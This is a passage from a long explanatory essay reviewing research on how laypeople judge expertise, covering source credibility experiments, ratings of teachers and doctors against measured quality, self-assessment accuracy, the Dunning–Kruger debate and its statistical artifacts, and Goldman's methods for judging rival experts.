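But abortion is an extreme case, and qualifications may count for more than views on less contested topics. The researchers also made the two careers as different as they could, and people might find it harder to rule out someone from a neighboring field, as with Pauling and vitamin C.

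### How much an author's expertise adds to a message

Readers often judge a claim after only a glance at who made it. Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, gave everyone the same German text about preparing for natural disasters and changed only the description of its author. The text boldly claimed that nature-based measures alone are enough to prevent such disasters.

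In the first experiment, 203 people from a university mailing list learned that the author either had a long academic career in the subject or had no academic background and only a personal interest, which began after a flood in the author's hometown. Readers rated the academic's expertise 5.97 out of 7 and the amateur's 3.51. Their ratings of the text's credibility differed much less, at 4.85 when the academic had supposedly written it and 4.47 when the amateur had. A second experiment, with 182 people from a crowdsourcing website, produced a similar gap in perceived expertise and no reliable difference in the text's credibility.

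The researchers suspected that living through a flood had given the amateur some authority, so they tested academic expertise and personal experience separately in a third experiment with 206 people. An academic career raised the text's credibility by about half a point. Living through a major flood and doing practical work on flood prevention had no detectable effect. The researchers think personal experience might matter more on a subject such as mental illness.

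People may therefore recognize an expert and still base their beliefs on the text itself. This limits what an impostor can gain from a false title, but it also means an amateur with a plausible text loses little by having no title.

Expertise also makes little difference to how people judge health claims on social media. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, reviewed 25 studies and pooled the experiments that compared expert sources, such as doctors and health agencies, with ordinary users. The experts were more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations, though the true average could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.39. Agencies were no more persuasive than individual doctors.

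The studies behind that average differ widely. In one experiment on TikTok videos about depression and suicide, viewers found a speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist less credible than one who appeared in casual clothes in a bedroom. In another, a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the accounts had many followers, but less persuasive if they had few. Simmonds and colleagues found this kind of reversal, in which expertise becomes a disadvantage when a secondary cue such as follower count is weak, in two of the four papers that looked for it.

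Experts have no clear advantage in getting their posts shared either. Across 17 comparisons of how often people shared posts or said they would, experts did better in seven, non-experts did better in four, and there was no difference in six.

There are several possible reasons why expertise has so little effect online. Users may not be paying attention to who is speaking, or they may value the experience of fellow patients, which doctors often lack. They may also doubt, with some reason, that the person is really a doctor. In 2022 the platform X began selling its verification badge, which had once confirmed the identity of notable accounts, to any subscriber with a confirmed phone number. Impersonations of companies and celebrities followed. Since impostors could buy the badge, users who stopped relying on it were right.

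### Ratings and measured skill

In these experiments, researchers decided who counted as an expert by writing the biographies. Students and patients have to judge real practitioners, and their ratings can be compared with those practitioners' results.

The best studies of teachers use courses with many sections, each with its own instructor but all taking the same final exam. If students can recognize good teaching, the sections with the highest-rated instructors should do best. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results. If ratings and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means the higher-rated of two instructors would have the better exam results about 64% of the time.

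Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that Cohen's estimate was far too high. Most of the studies covered only a handful of sections, and with five sections a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so the small studies that got into print tended to show large correlations. In the 97 studies they analyzed, the correlation was 0.23, and it fell to 0.12 after they corrected for this bias. At 0.12, the higher-rated of two instructors is the better one about 54% of the time. In the 34 studies that took account of students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

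Many researchers think student ratings of teaching are valid on the whole, and *A literature review of the research on students' evaluation of teaching* describes this as the mainstream view. But Cohen's review is one of the works cited most often for this view, and there is strong evidence that small studies inflated its result.

Patients seem to have the same difficulty. John Chang and colleagues, in *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006), compared the ratings of 236 vulnerable older Americans with the care they had received for up to 22 conditions. Patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher ratings, but the technical quality of the care had no significant effect on their ratings. RAND (2006) reports that these patients rated their care at about 9 out of 10 on average, although they received the recommended care only 55% of the time.

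*Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care compared with objective records* (Rao, Clarke and colleagues, 2006) compared older patients' ratings of technical quality with records from 18 medical practices in southeast England. The ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with how well a practice controlled high blood pressure and –0.05 with flu vaccination. With so few practices, these figures are very uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from –0.19 to 0.67.

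Heart surgery offers a larger sample and a more objective measure of skill, because five American states publish each surgeon's death rate after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, found online ratings for 590 of these surgeons. The correlation between ratings and death rates was –0.06. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5 both for the quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates (at most 0.41%) and for the quarter with the highest (at least 2.34%). The typical rating came from only four reviews, so it was unlikely to be precise, but people choosing a surgeon online have only those few reviews to go on. In a survey that Okike and colleagues cite, 35% of people who had looked up doctors' ratings said they had picked a doctor because of good ratings.

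Bad ratings don't reliably identify bad doctors either. HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance* describes a study of 78 specialists by Timothy Daskivich and colleagues, in which only 5% to 32% of those with low performance scores also had low patient ratings. Patients' ratings don't consistently match doctors' opinions of one another. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) found no overall difference in ratings between 1,142 physicians named top doctors by their peers and about 40,000 others, although ratings did differ in four specialties.

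Patients seem to be good judges of what they can see. *Patients’ Ratings of Family Physician Practices on the Internet* reports that online ratings in England correlated at 0.36 to 0.48 with official surveys of patients' experience, such as how easily they could get through by phone, but at less than 0.2 with measures of clinical quality. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that supervisors' ratings of young doctors' professionalism and communication predicted how patients would rate those doctors a year later. Patients and supervisors evidently notice the same things about a doctor's manner. *The GP Patient Survey for use in primary care* explains that England's national patient survey left out technical care because earlier evidence suggested that patients confuse it with how doctors treat them personally.

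Ratings of whole hospitals are more informative. *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) compared patients' ratings of 927 American hospitals with the hospitals' technical performance and found correlations of 0.15 to 0.63. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 1,390 hospitals, those with the top safety grade, an A, had an average patient score of 3.34 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for those with a C.

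One likely reason is that a hospital's score averages many patients' opinions, so individual quirks cancel out. Hospital patients can also observe some of what keeps them safe, such as whether nurses explain things clearly, which was one of the best predictors of an A grade in Kang's data. Neither advantage helps someone judging a single doctor after one appointment.

All the teachers and surgeons in these studies were real. The difference between a surgeon and someone who never trained is much larger than the difference between a good surgeon and a mediocre one, and patients might well notice it. But in fields where most complaints clear up without treatment, an impostor who listens carefully could be rated as highly as a doctor who does the same.

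People who know the work judge it better. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* compares clients' and staff's opinions of clinics in Ghana with the clinics' technical quality. The correlation with technical quality was –0.10 for clients' opinions and 0.46 for staff's. Staff have a motive to praise their own workplace, but if they did so to the same degree everywhere, every clinic's score would rise and the ranking would not change.

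## Self-rated competence and the Dunning–Kruger effect

The simplest way to find out how competent people are is to ask them. Surgeons have seen far more of their own work than any patient has, so a surgeon's self-rating might be better evidence than a page of online reviews, provided that surgeons know how good they are and are willing to say so. Most of the research is about whether people can judge their own competence.

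### How well people know their own ability

In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score or a supervisor's evaluation. The average correlation was 0.29. Under the same bell-curve assumption used for the teachers' ratings, when two people are picked at random, the one who rates themselves higher is the more able one about 59% of the time. The table applies this conversion to different kinds of ability.

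| Ability | Correlation of self-rating with performance | How often the higher self-rater is the better performer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language competence | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% |

The figure for language comes from a single meta-analysis and may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.47 across 67 studies. Even so, people judge their language skills unusually well. Zell and Krizan think this is because people get constant feedback on their language and the answers are plainly right or wrong. With nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face or posture whether they are lying, people seldom learn whether they guessed correctly.

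Self-ratings are least reliable in fields with little feedback, where a layperson also has little else to go on. A healer who sees each client once, for example, doesn't learn who recovered, and neither does the next client.

People rate themselves more accurately on specific skills than on broad abilities. In the seven meta-analyses that compared the two, self-ratings of a particular skill had an average correlation of 0.28 with performance, compared with 0.18 for broad self-ratings. A basketball player who says "I'm athletic" can be thinking of whichever sport they play best, but that is harder to do when the question is about free throws.

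A correlation of 0.29 is weak but still informative. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 38% of the most able quarter of people would also be in the top quarter for self-ratings, compared with 14% of the least able quarter. A very high self-rating would therefore be about 2.7 times as common among the most able as among the least able, which is a better likelihood ratio than that of a cue nearly everyone shows. However, most people in these studies were students and employees who had little reason to mislead the researchers, whereas an impostor has a reason to claim excellence and can easily do so.

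Correlations also don't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If everyone added 20 points to an accurate self-rating, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Unskilled and unaware

The best-known claim about how people misjudge their own competence is that the least competent overrate themselves the most. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, after Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). The paper argued that people often need the same knowledge to do something well as to notice that they have done it badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, will break it and then miss the mistake on rereading. Kruger and Dunning called this combination of performing poorly and failing to realize it a "dual burden". They said such people lack metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge or performance.

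Kruger and Dunning ran four experiments with Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The lowest-scoring quarter stood at the 12th percentile on average, meaning about 12% of the group did worse, but these students put their own ability to recognize what is funny at the 58th.

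Humor is partly a matter of taste, so the other experiments used tests with right answers. The table compares students' actual rank by score with the rank they thought they had.

| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual percentile | Lowest quarter: own estimate | Highest quarter: actual percentile | Highest quarter: own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
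| English grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The lowest quarter also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. On the 20-question logic test, they thought they had 14.2 right and actually had 9.6.

The card problems produced the most extreme result. Each showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other." Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4. Nothing on the other side of the 7 could break the rule, though it is a tempting choice. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter of students thought they had solved 5.5 of the ten problems but had solved 0.3.

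Kruger and Dunning then gave half of the students a short lesson in solving such problems and had everyone mark their own earlier answers as right or wrong. In the lowest quarter, students who had the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who did an unrelated task. The taught students lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3.

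This is good evidence for part of the theory, since students who didn't know the method couldn't see their mistakes until they learned it. But the task suits the theory unusually well, because a single misunderstanding makes almost every answer wrong and feels like the right method to the student using it. Students in the highest quarter all scored ten out of ten, so they couldn't have overestimated their scores even if their self-knowledge had been poor.

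### The popular version

Kruger and Dunning found that the lowest-scoring quarter rated themselves below the highest-scoring quarter on every test, as the table shows. The lowest quarter overestimated themselves the most because their scores were so low. The 2010 blog post *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't* describes a common misreading of this result, that the less competent people are, the more competent they think they are.

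The misreading persists. Dawson and de Meza (2026), who criticize the effect, repeated it in an article for general readers, writing that the 1999 paper found the least competent people to be the most confident.

Another popular version is a curve on which confidence rises quickly after a little learning to a peak called "Mount Stupid", drops sharply, and then climbs slowly as real competence develops. Gabriel and Bitsch (2026), in *Do opinion leaders know more?*, point out that this curve isn't in the 1999 paper. Kruger and Dunning couldn't have drawn it, because they didn't follow beginners as they learned a subject. The closest they came was the lesson on card problems, after which the weakest students became less confident.

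In the 1999 results, students who ranked themselves higher were, if anything, slightly more likely to do well on the test. The results therefore don't support the rule that both versions suggest for spotting impostors, which is to distrust whoever is surest.

### The same pattern without any difference in insight

A more serious problem with Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that their main result could appear even if skill had no effect on how well people judge themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how good they are, and everyone guesses they are a bit better than average, at the 60th percentile. The lowest quarter of scorers have a true average percentile of 12.5, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. The highest quarter have a true average of 87.5, so they underestimate themselves by 27.5. A graph of these numbers would look much like the one from 1999, where the lowest quarter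 overestimated themselves by about 50 points.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this problem. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. They argued that regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom about equally large, whereas the lowest quarter's errors were much larger. Their argument would be right if people's guesses centered on the 50th percentile, since both groups would then be off by 37.5 points. But if everyone's guess moved up to 60, the error would grow by ten points at the bottom and shrink by ten at the top. In 2002, two other psychologists, Krueger and Mueller, argued that regression and a general tendency to feel above average could together explain the results.

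In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025) had 593 Americans judge the accuracy of 18 cancer news headlines and then rank themselves against other Americans. The three lower-scoring quarters each placed themselves near the 60th percentile, and the top quarter placed themselves at the 71st. The worst performers therefore overestimated themselves the most, but their self-ratings were no higher than those of people in the middle.

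Luck adds to the problem. Suppose a student usually gets 13 out of 20 on a certain kind of test, knows this, and so predicts a 13. If the student has a bad day and scores 10, they appear to have overestimated themselves by three points. The lowest-scoring quarter will include many unlucky people like this, and the highest-scoring quarter will include lucky ones who seem to have underestimated themselves.

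Researchers usually measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's score from their own estimate of it, then test whether the difference is larger for people with low scores. It almost has to be, because subtracting a lower score leaves a larger difference. Even if the scores and estimates were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, overconfidence and score would have a correlation of about –0.71. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, conclude that researchers shouldn't use such difference scores to measure self-knowledge at all.

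In a study by Claessens and colleagues, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of ten. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 35% right and the highest about 55%, but the average self-rating was close to seven at every level. Subtracting scores from self-ratings therefore gives the familiar Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. However, the visitors also said how certain they were of each answer, and the lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the highest, a difference that the overall self-ratings did not show.

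### Attempts to settle it

Showing that an artifact could produce the pattern doesn't prove that nothing else contributes to it. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested for a real effect using measured and self-rated intelligence in the general population. They reasoned that if low ability damages self-knowledge, self-ratings should scatter more widely around the truth among low scorers than among high scorers. The line relating self-ratings to scores should also bend, staying flat among low scorers, who can't judge themselves, and rising among higher scorers, who can. Regression to the mean would produce neither feature. Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less evidence for the effect with these tests than Kruger and Dunning had found by comparing quarters, and concluded that it was mostly a statistical artifact. McIntosh and colleagues report that some later analyses of this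 kind find genuine misjudgment among poor performers, but that it is negligible in practice and affects only a few extreme cases.

Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala then made the statistical case to a wider audience in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Dunning replied in the same magazine with *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), in which he makes several points that deserve separate answers.

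Feld, Sauermann and de Grip tested whether luck explains the Dunning–Kruger effect. They asked economics students to predict their mark on an exam but sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses. An unlucky exam could therefore no longer both put a student in the low-ability group and make that student look overconfident. The effect shrank but survived, so luck alone doesn't explain it. However, the same pattern would still appear if all the students expected about the same mark, and the study doesn't rule that out.

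Dunning also cites Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, who gave a logic quiz and a grammar quiz, each to more than 3,500 people. They compared mathematical models of how people judge their own answers. The model that best fitted the results assumed that poor performers were worse at telling whether an answer was right, and a model in which everyone judged equally well fitted less closely. This supports the 1999 theory more directly.

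In his most striking example, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Before watching a video of themselves, only three of the 36 recognized that they had failed, and only 17 did afterward. These figures don't show that the weaker students had less insight, because the result would look the same if nearly all 95 had assumed they would pass.

Finally, Dunning argues that the misjudgments are real whatever causes them. In a study of more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on a final exam had expected a B– on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. He is right that this matters in practice, because a layperson who heard only the students' expectations would think the best and worst differed by two-thirds of a grade, when they actually differed by nearly three grades. That would be a good reason to give self-ratings little weight,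 even if statistical noise explained all of the misjudgments.

Later in 2022, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested the dual-burden theory directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They committed to their method before collecting data and used a test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. They looked at people's confidence in each answer instead of one overall self-rating, so they could measure different parts of self-knowledge.

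People who did badly were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But this was because they had less information about their answers, and they used what they had as efficiently as everyone else. They were also less confident overall than good performers, as they should have been. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern in the researchers' data came overwhelmingly from the test scores, not from these differences in self-knowledge.

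Both sides of the Dunning–Kruger debate now accept that people who know little are worse at spotting their own mistakes. They disagree about whether this makes such people overrate themselves overall, and the evidence from individual answers suggests that it mostly doesn't.

### Grouping people by what they expect

In 2026 the University of Bath announced that the effect might be the wrong way round, with the most capable people being the most overconfident. The announcement was based on *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, a paper in Psychological Review by Chris Dawson and David de Meza. The paper is mainly about why overconfidence evolved, but it also reanalyzes data from several thousand people in a large repetition of the original experiments.

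Instead of grouping people by score and comparing their estimates, a researcher can group them by estimate and compare their scores. This stops bad luck on the test from making low scorers look overconfident, but it creates a similar bias among people with high estimates. Suppose that scores and estimates have the same average and spread, and a correlation of 0.3. People who score 20 points below average will typically rate themselves only six points below, so they overestimate by 14. People who rate themselves 20 points above average will typically score only six points above, so they also overestimate by 14. The same data therefore make the worst performers look the most overconfident when people are grouped by score, and the most confident people look the most overconfident when they are grouped by estimate.

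Dawson and de Meza knew that grouping people by their estimates wasn't enough, so they used a method that treats the randomness in scores and in estimates equally. They found that people with high expectations did better on the tests and also overestimated themselves more. The first finding is safer, and it agrees with the positive correlations in nearly all earlier work. The second depends on how much of the randomness belongs to each measure. A person's single guess at their own score might be much noisier than a 20-question test, or much less so, and a method that assumes too little noise in the guesses will make confident people look more overconfident than they are. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that incompetent people are especially overconfident, but weaker evidence that capable people are.

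For a layperson, though, grouping people by their self-estimates is more useful than grouping them by score. A researcher with test scores can ask how confident the worst performers were, but someone choosing a financial adviser has to guess ability from a self-rating. They need to know how people who rate themselves highly tend to perform. On average, such people perform slightly better than others, whether or not the Dunning–Kruger effect is real.

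Dawson and de Meza also offer a theory of why self-belief remains a sign of ability even though most people overrate themselves. Too much self-belief does less harm to capable people. A novice driver with total self-belief is likely to crash, while an equally confident near-expert usually gets away with it. High self-belief is therefore a credible sign of ability, much as a peacock's heavy tail is a sign of health because only a strong bird can carry one. The theory works for drivers because they risk being hurt by their own mistakes, but not for a seller of cancer cures, whose patients suffer most of the harm.

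### People who know little and people who are mistaken

The newest test of the popular version, published in October 2026, concerns a group that commentators often accuse of ignorant overconfidence. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses, vaccines and probability, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses." After each answer, people rated their confidence on a four-step scale from "not at all" to "very". The researchers averaged each person's confidence in right and wrong answers separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages, so that having many wrong answers wouldn't by itself lower the result.

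Confidence rose with knowledge (correlation 0.26). People who doubted official accounts of Covid-19 tended to know somewhat less and were, if anything, a little less confident. The best-informed people were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the least-informed were about equally unsure in both cases.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ignorance makes people confident. It is less decisive against Kruger and Dunning, who also found that confidence rose with ability and only claimed that it rose too little. Because participants rated their confidence in words instead of percentages, we can't determine whether "a little confident" is too confident for someone who gets 28% of the answers right. Only 21 people leaned skeptical overall, and just two did so strongly, so we can't learn much from the study about the committed skeptics who write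 the books and run the websites.

Dunning told McGill University in 2021 that the Dunning–Kruger effect "has more to do with being misinformed rather than uninformed." Someone who has never learned the boiling point of mercury knows that they don't know it, but someone who thinks Glasgow is the capital of Scotland will say so with confidence.

One of Dunning's experiments used financial questions. If £100 earns 5% a year, compounded annually, it grows to about £265 in 20 years. Some people assume the money grows by £5 every year and answer £200. They are quite sure because they have applied a rule, while people with no rule are more aware that they are guessing. Dunning says the effect is strongest among people with a systematic misconception like this one.

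He also cites a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third of whom claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. This group knew the least about autism and believed many myths about it. McIntosh and colleagues object that the knowledge test included the discredited link between autism and a childhood vaccine, so it is unsurprising that people who did badly also opposed the vaccine. This doesn't explain away their high opinion of their own knowledge, but it does suggest where the opinion came from, since someone who believes the vaccine causes autism will naturally think they know what causes autism.

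Most sincere impostors are probably misinformed, not uninformed. Kruger and Dunning noted that people rarely overestimate their ability to rebuild an engine or translate Slovenian proverbs, because they can't begin to do either. People who set up as healers, however, all have some idea of how healing works. The "holistic" healer in Fileva's example presumably has a theory that yields an answer for every patient. The general-population studies mostly measure people with patchy knowledge and no theory, so they may be weak evidence about such a person. In a field with an attractive false theory, a high self-rating could easily be more common among impostors than among experts.

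### Do experts know where their knowledge ends?

Genuine experts are somewhat better than novices at judging what they don't know, but not so exact that a layperson can simply rely on their warnings. Kruger and Dunning cite earlier studies in which physicists were better than novices at judging how hard a physics problem was, and experienced chess players were better at predicting how many looks they would need to memorize a position. In Kruger and Dunning's own studies, some of the best students' apparent modesty came from misjudging other people. On the grammar test, the top quarter estimated their own scores almost exactly (16.9 right answers against an actual 16.4) but thought their classmates had done about as well. After grading some classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank.

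Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, looked for the same advantage in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when experts chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as non-experts were in theirs, and sometimes more so.

This fits the virus quiz, in which people at every level were about equally unsure when they were wrong. It is a problem for anyone relying on an expert's tone of voice, because a real expert will be right more often and sound surer when right, but may not sound any more hesitant than an amateur when wrong.

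Experts can also misjudge how well they understand something they can do. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a model which predicts well tends to strengthen this belief. In the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three results with dice was most likely. He calculated the right answer but gave a faulty explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different questions. The essay argues from examples and doesn't measure how common this is, but Newton's case shows that even a great mathematician can be right without knowing why. A layperson who asks only for a prediction may do better than one who also asks for the reasons.

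AI widens the gap between what people can produce and what they understand. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with or without a language model. In the first, which had 246 participants, those who used the model scored about three points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their scores by about four. The tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate the most shrank or vanished. Someone who judges their competence by the quality of their AI-assisted work can therefore be sincerely wrong about what they could do alone.

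### What modesty and self-assurance are worth

The minority of people who advertise themselves as experts have already rated themselves highly, which would make their self-ratings less useful even if everyone were honest. If every surgeon in a directory claims to be excellent, the claim can't help anyone choose between them, though self-ratings might still help distinguish surgeons from the general public.

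People who like to advise others may be more overconfident than most. Gabriel and Bitsch asked 2,022 Germans to judge nine statements about farming and say how sure they were of each answer, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. People who saw themselves as opinion leaders on the subject were more confident than the rest and used more media, but their answers were no more accurate. Confidence and media use predicted who claimed to be an opinion leader much better than knowledge did. These opinion leaders were amateurs talking to friends rather than professionals selling advice, but they are more like the people a layperson has to judge than psychology students are.

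Professionals also have reasons to sound surer than they are. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, and finds that advisers display overconfidence to promote themselves even when others punish them for it. A client therefore hears a self-rating inflated by self-promotion, and can't easily tell how much to discount it.

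Modesty is not a reliable sign of expertise. The idea that real experts are humble about their abilities is as poorly supported as the idea that the least competent people are the most confident. Kruger and Dunning's best students underestimated themselves but still placed themselves well above average, at the 68th to 79th percentile. An impostor can also fake modesty as easily as confidence.

The wording of the question matters too. *The trouble with overconfidence* reports that people tend to overestimate their score on a hard task but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On an easy task they do the reverse. An honest tax adviser might therefore say "I'm better than most" about simple returns and "I'm not sure I'm any better than the others" about complicated ones, even if the adviser ranks the same among peers on both. A question about results, such as how many similar cases the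 adviser has handled and how many went wrong, avoids this comparison and has an answer that someone could check.

A low self-rating is more useful than a high one when the speaker loses something by giving it. If a mechanic says, "I don't work on transmissions, try the garage on the corner," the customer should usually believe it and have the transmission repaired elsewhere, since the mechanic is giving up a job. The customer learns little from this about how good the mechanic is with brakes, because an impostor could also turn away work that would expose them.

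## Judging an expert's arguments without the expert's knowledge

Most people who claim expertise give some reasons for what they say, and a layperson can pay attention to those reasons and ignore the tone of voice. But laypeople often hear little of the reasoning. Goldman points out that an expert may defend a view in full only at a conference or in a professional journal, while the public gets a short secondhand account in the press. When two rivals argue in front of a layperson, as they might in court, Goldman thinks the layperson could learn something by following the arguments or, failing that, by watching how well each side answers the other's.

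### Following the argument

Goldman says a listener has direct argumentative justification for an expert's conclusion when the listener has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. A roofer might say, "The stain on your ceiling is under the chimney and it only grows when the rain comes from the west, so the water is getting in on the chimney's west side." The homeowner has seen the stain, remembers the weather and can follow the inference, so it hardly matters whether the roofer is an expert.

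Few arguments in medicine or engineering are this open, because a non-expert can't check most of their steps. Goldman adds that non-experts don't know most of the objections specialists would raise, or the replies to them.

Listeners don't seem to make up for this with caution. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) describes an experiment in which one group judged science headlines such as "Why antibiotics don't cure the flu" and another group judged the same headlines reversed. If 70% of the first group believe a headline, about 30% of the second should believe its opposite, so the average should be 50%. The averages tended to be well above 50%, which means people lean toward believing whatever they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones, which is the ability a layperson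 needs more when listening to an impostor.

Omissions are even harder to catch. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) describes a study in which he and Deanna Caputo asked psychology graduate students from across the United States to criticize the methods of four pieces of research, each planted with a varying number of flaws. Students who missed more flaws did not rate their own critiques any lower, because they did not know what they had missed. When the researchers told them, they lowered their opinion of their skill, except where it concerned their own research. These students were training to do such work, so a layperson would presumably do worse. Someone else has to point out the omissions, and a rival expert has both the knowledge and the motive to do it.

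### Watching the debate

Goldman's other route, indirect argumentative justification, relies on how well each expert answers the other. Suppose two engineers testify about why a balcony fell. The first blames overcrowding. The second replies that the balcony had held more people the summer before, and the first has no answer. When the second blames corroded bolts, the first doesn't rebut it. A juror can't tell whether that sort of corrosion weakens a bolt enough to matter, but can see that only the second engineer answered the other's evidence. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from mere skill in debating.

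The juror then infers that the second engineer knows more about balconies, since that best explains the difference in performance, and that someone who knows more is likelier to be right. Neither inference requires the juror to understand corrosion. The juror has reasons to think that one expert has better reasons, a possibility Goldman accuses Hardwig of neglecting. Goldman regards this evidence as real but inconclusive, and he puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly each side replies, since coaching can produce that.

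Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that coaching also makes rebuttals an unreliable sign of expertise. Drawing on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, he argues that rebuttals which convince a layperson show familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, and that an industry's paid advocate can have plenty of both. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. His main example is climate change, where he thinks the dispute persists partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

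Whether a debate's clear winner is likely to be the genuine expert depends on preparation, as some invented numbers show. If neither the expert nor the impostor has rehearsed, the expert might clearly win 60% of their debates and the impostor 10%, with the audience unable to pick a winner in the rest. A clear winner is then the expert six times out of seven. If the impostor rehearses for a year while the expert works in the laboratory, the expert might win 20% and the impostor 50%, so a clear winner is the impostor five times out of seven. The audience may see much the same performance in both cases.

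"Every time" is probably too strong, and Levy offers no experiment to support it. Still, he seems right about public debates, where most participants are good at debating. Two doctors who disagree at a patient's bedside haven't prepared for an audience, so an objection that one of them can't answer is stronger evidence.

A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly suggested looking for the side whose arguments the other side can't answer sensibly. The commenter thought this works fairly well for telling fakes from people with real knowledge, provided that one side is right, but much less well after a long exchange of arguments, as in politics. The same person proposed that real experts spend a lot of time correcting popular misconceptions, while fakes sell people what they already believe. Others objected that some snake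 oil sellers make their living by "correcting" common beliefs, and that sincere impostors will correct people too.

The word "sensibly" is also a problem, because a listener counting unanswered objections has to tell an answer from something that only sounds like one. Dr. Fox took questions for half an hour, and his audience was satisfied with the replies.

### The flawed evaluator

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, describes the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they misjudge others in systematic ways.

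The earliest evidence comes from the grammar test in the 1999 study. Four to six weeks after the test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the lowest-scoring quarter and the 19 in the highest. Each student received five classmates' tests, chosen to match the class's average and spread, and estimated how many of the 20 questions each classmate had got right. Then the students looked at their own tests again and rated themselves again.

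| | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between grades given and classmates' real scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over five tests, in questions | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Own estimated percentile before grading | 61 | 70 |
| Own estimated percentile after grading | 65 | 80 |

The weak students were off by about three and a half questions per test and the strong ones by a little under two. Still, assuming a bell curve, the weak students' correlation of 0.37 would let them pick the better of two classmates about 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the strong students and 50% for guessing.

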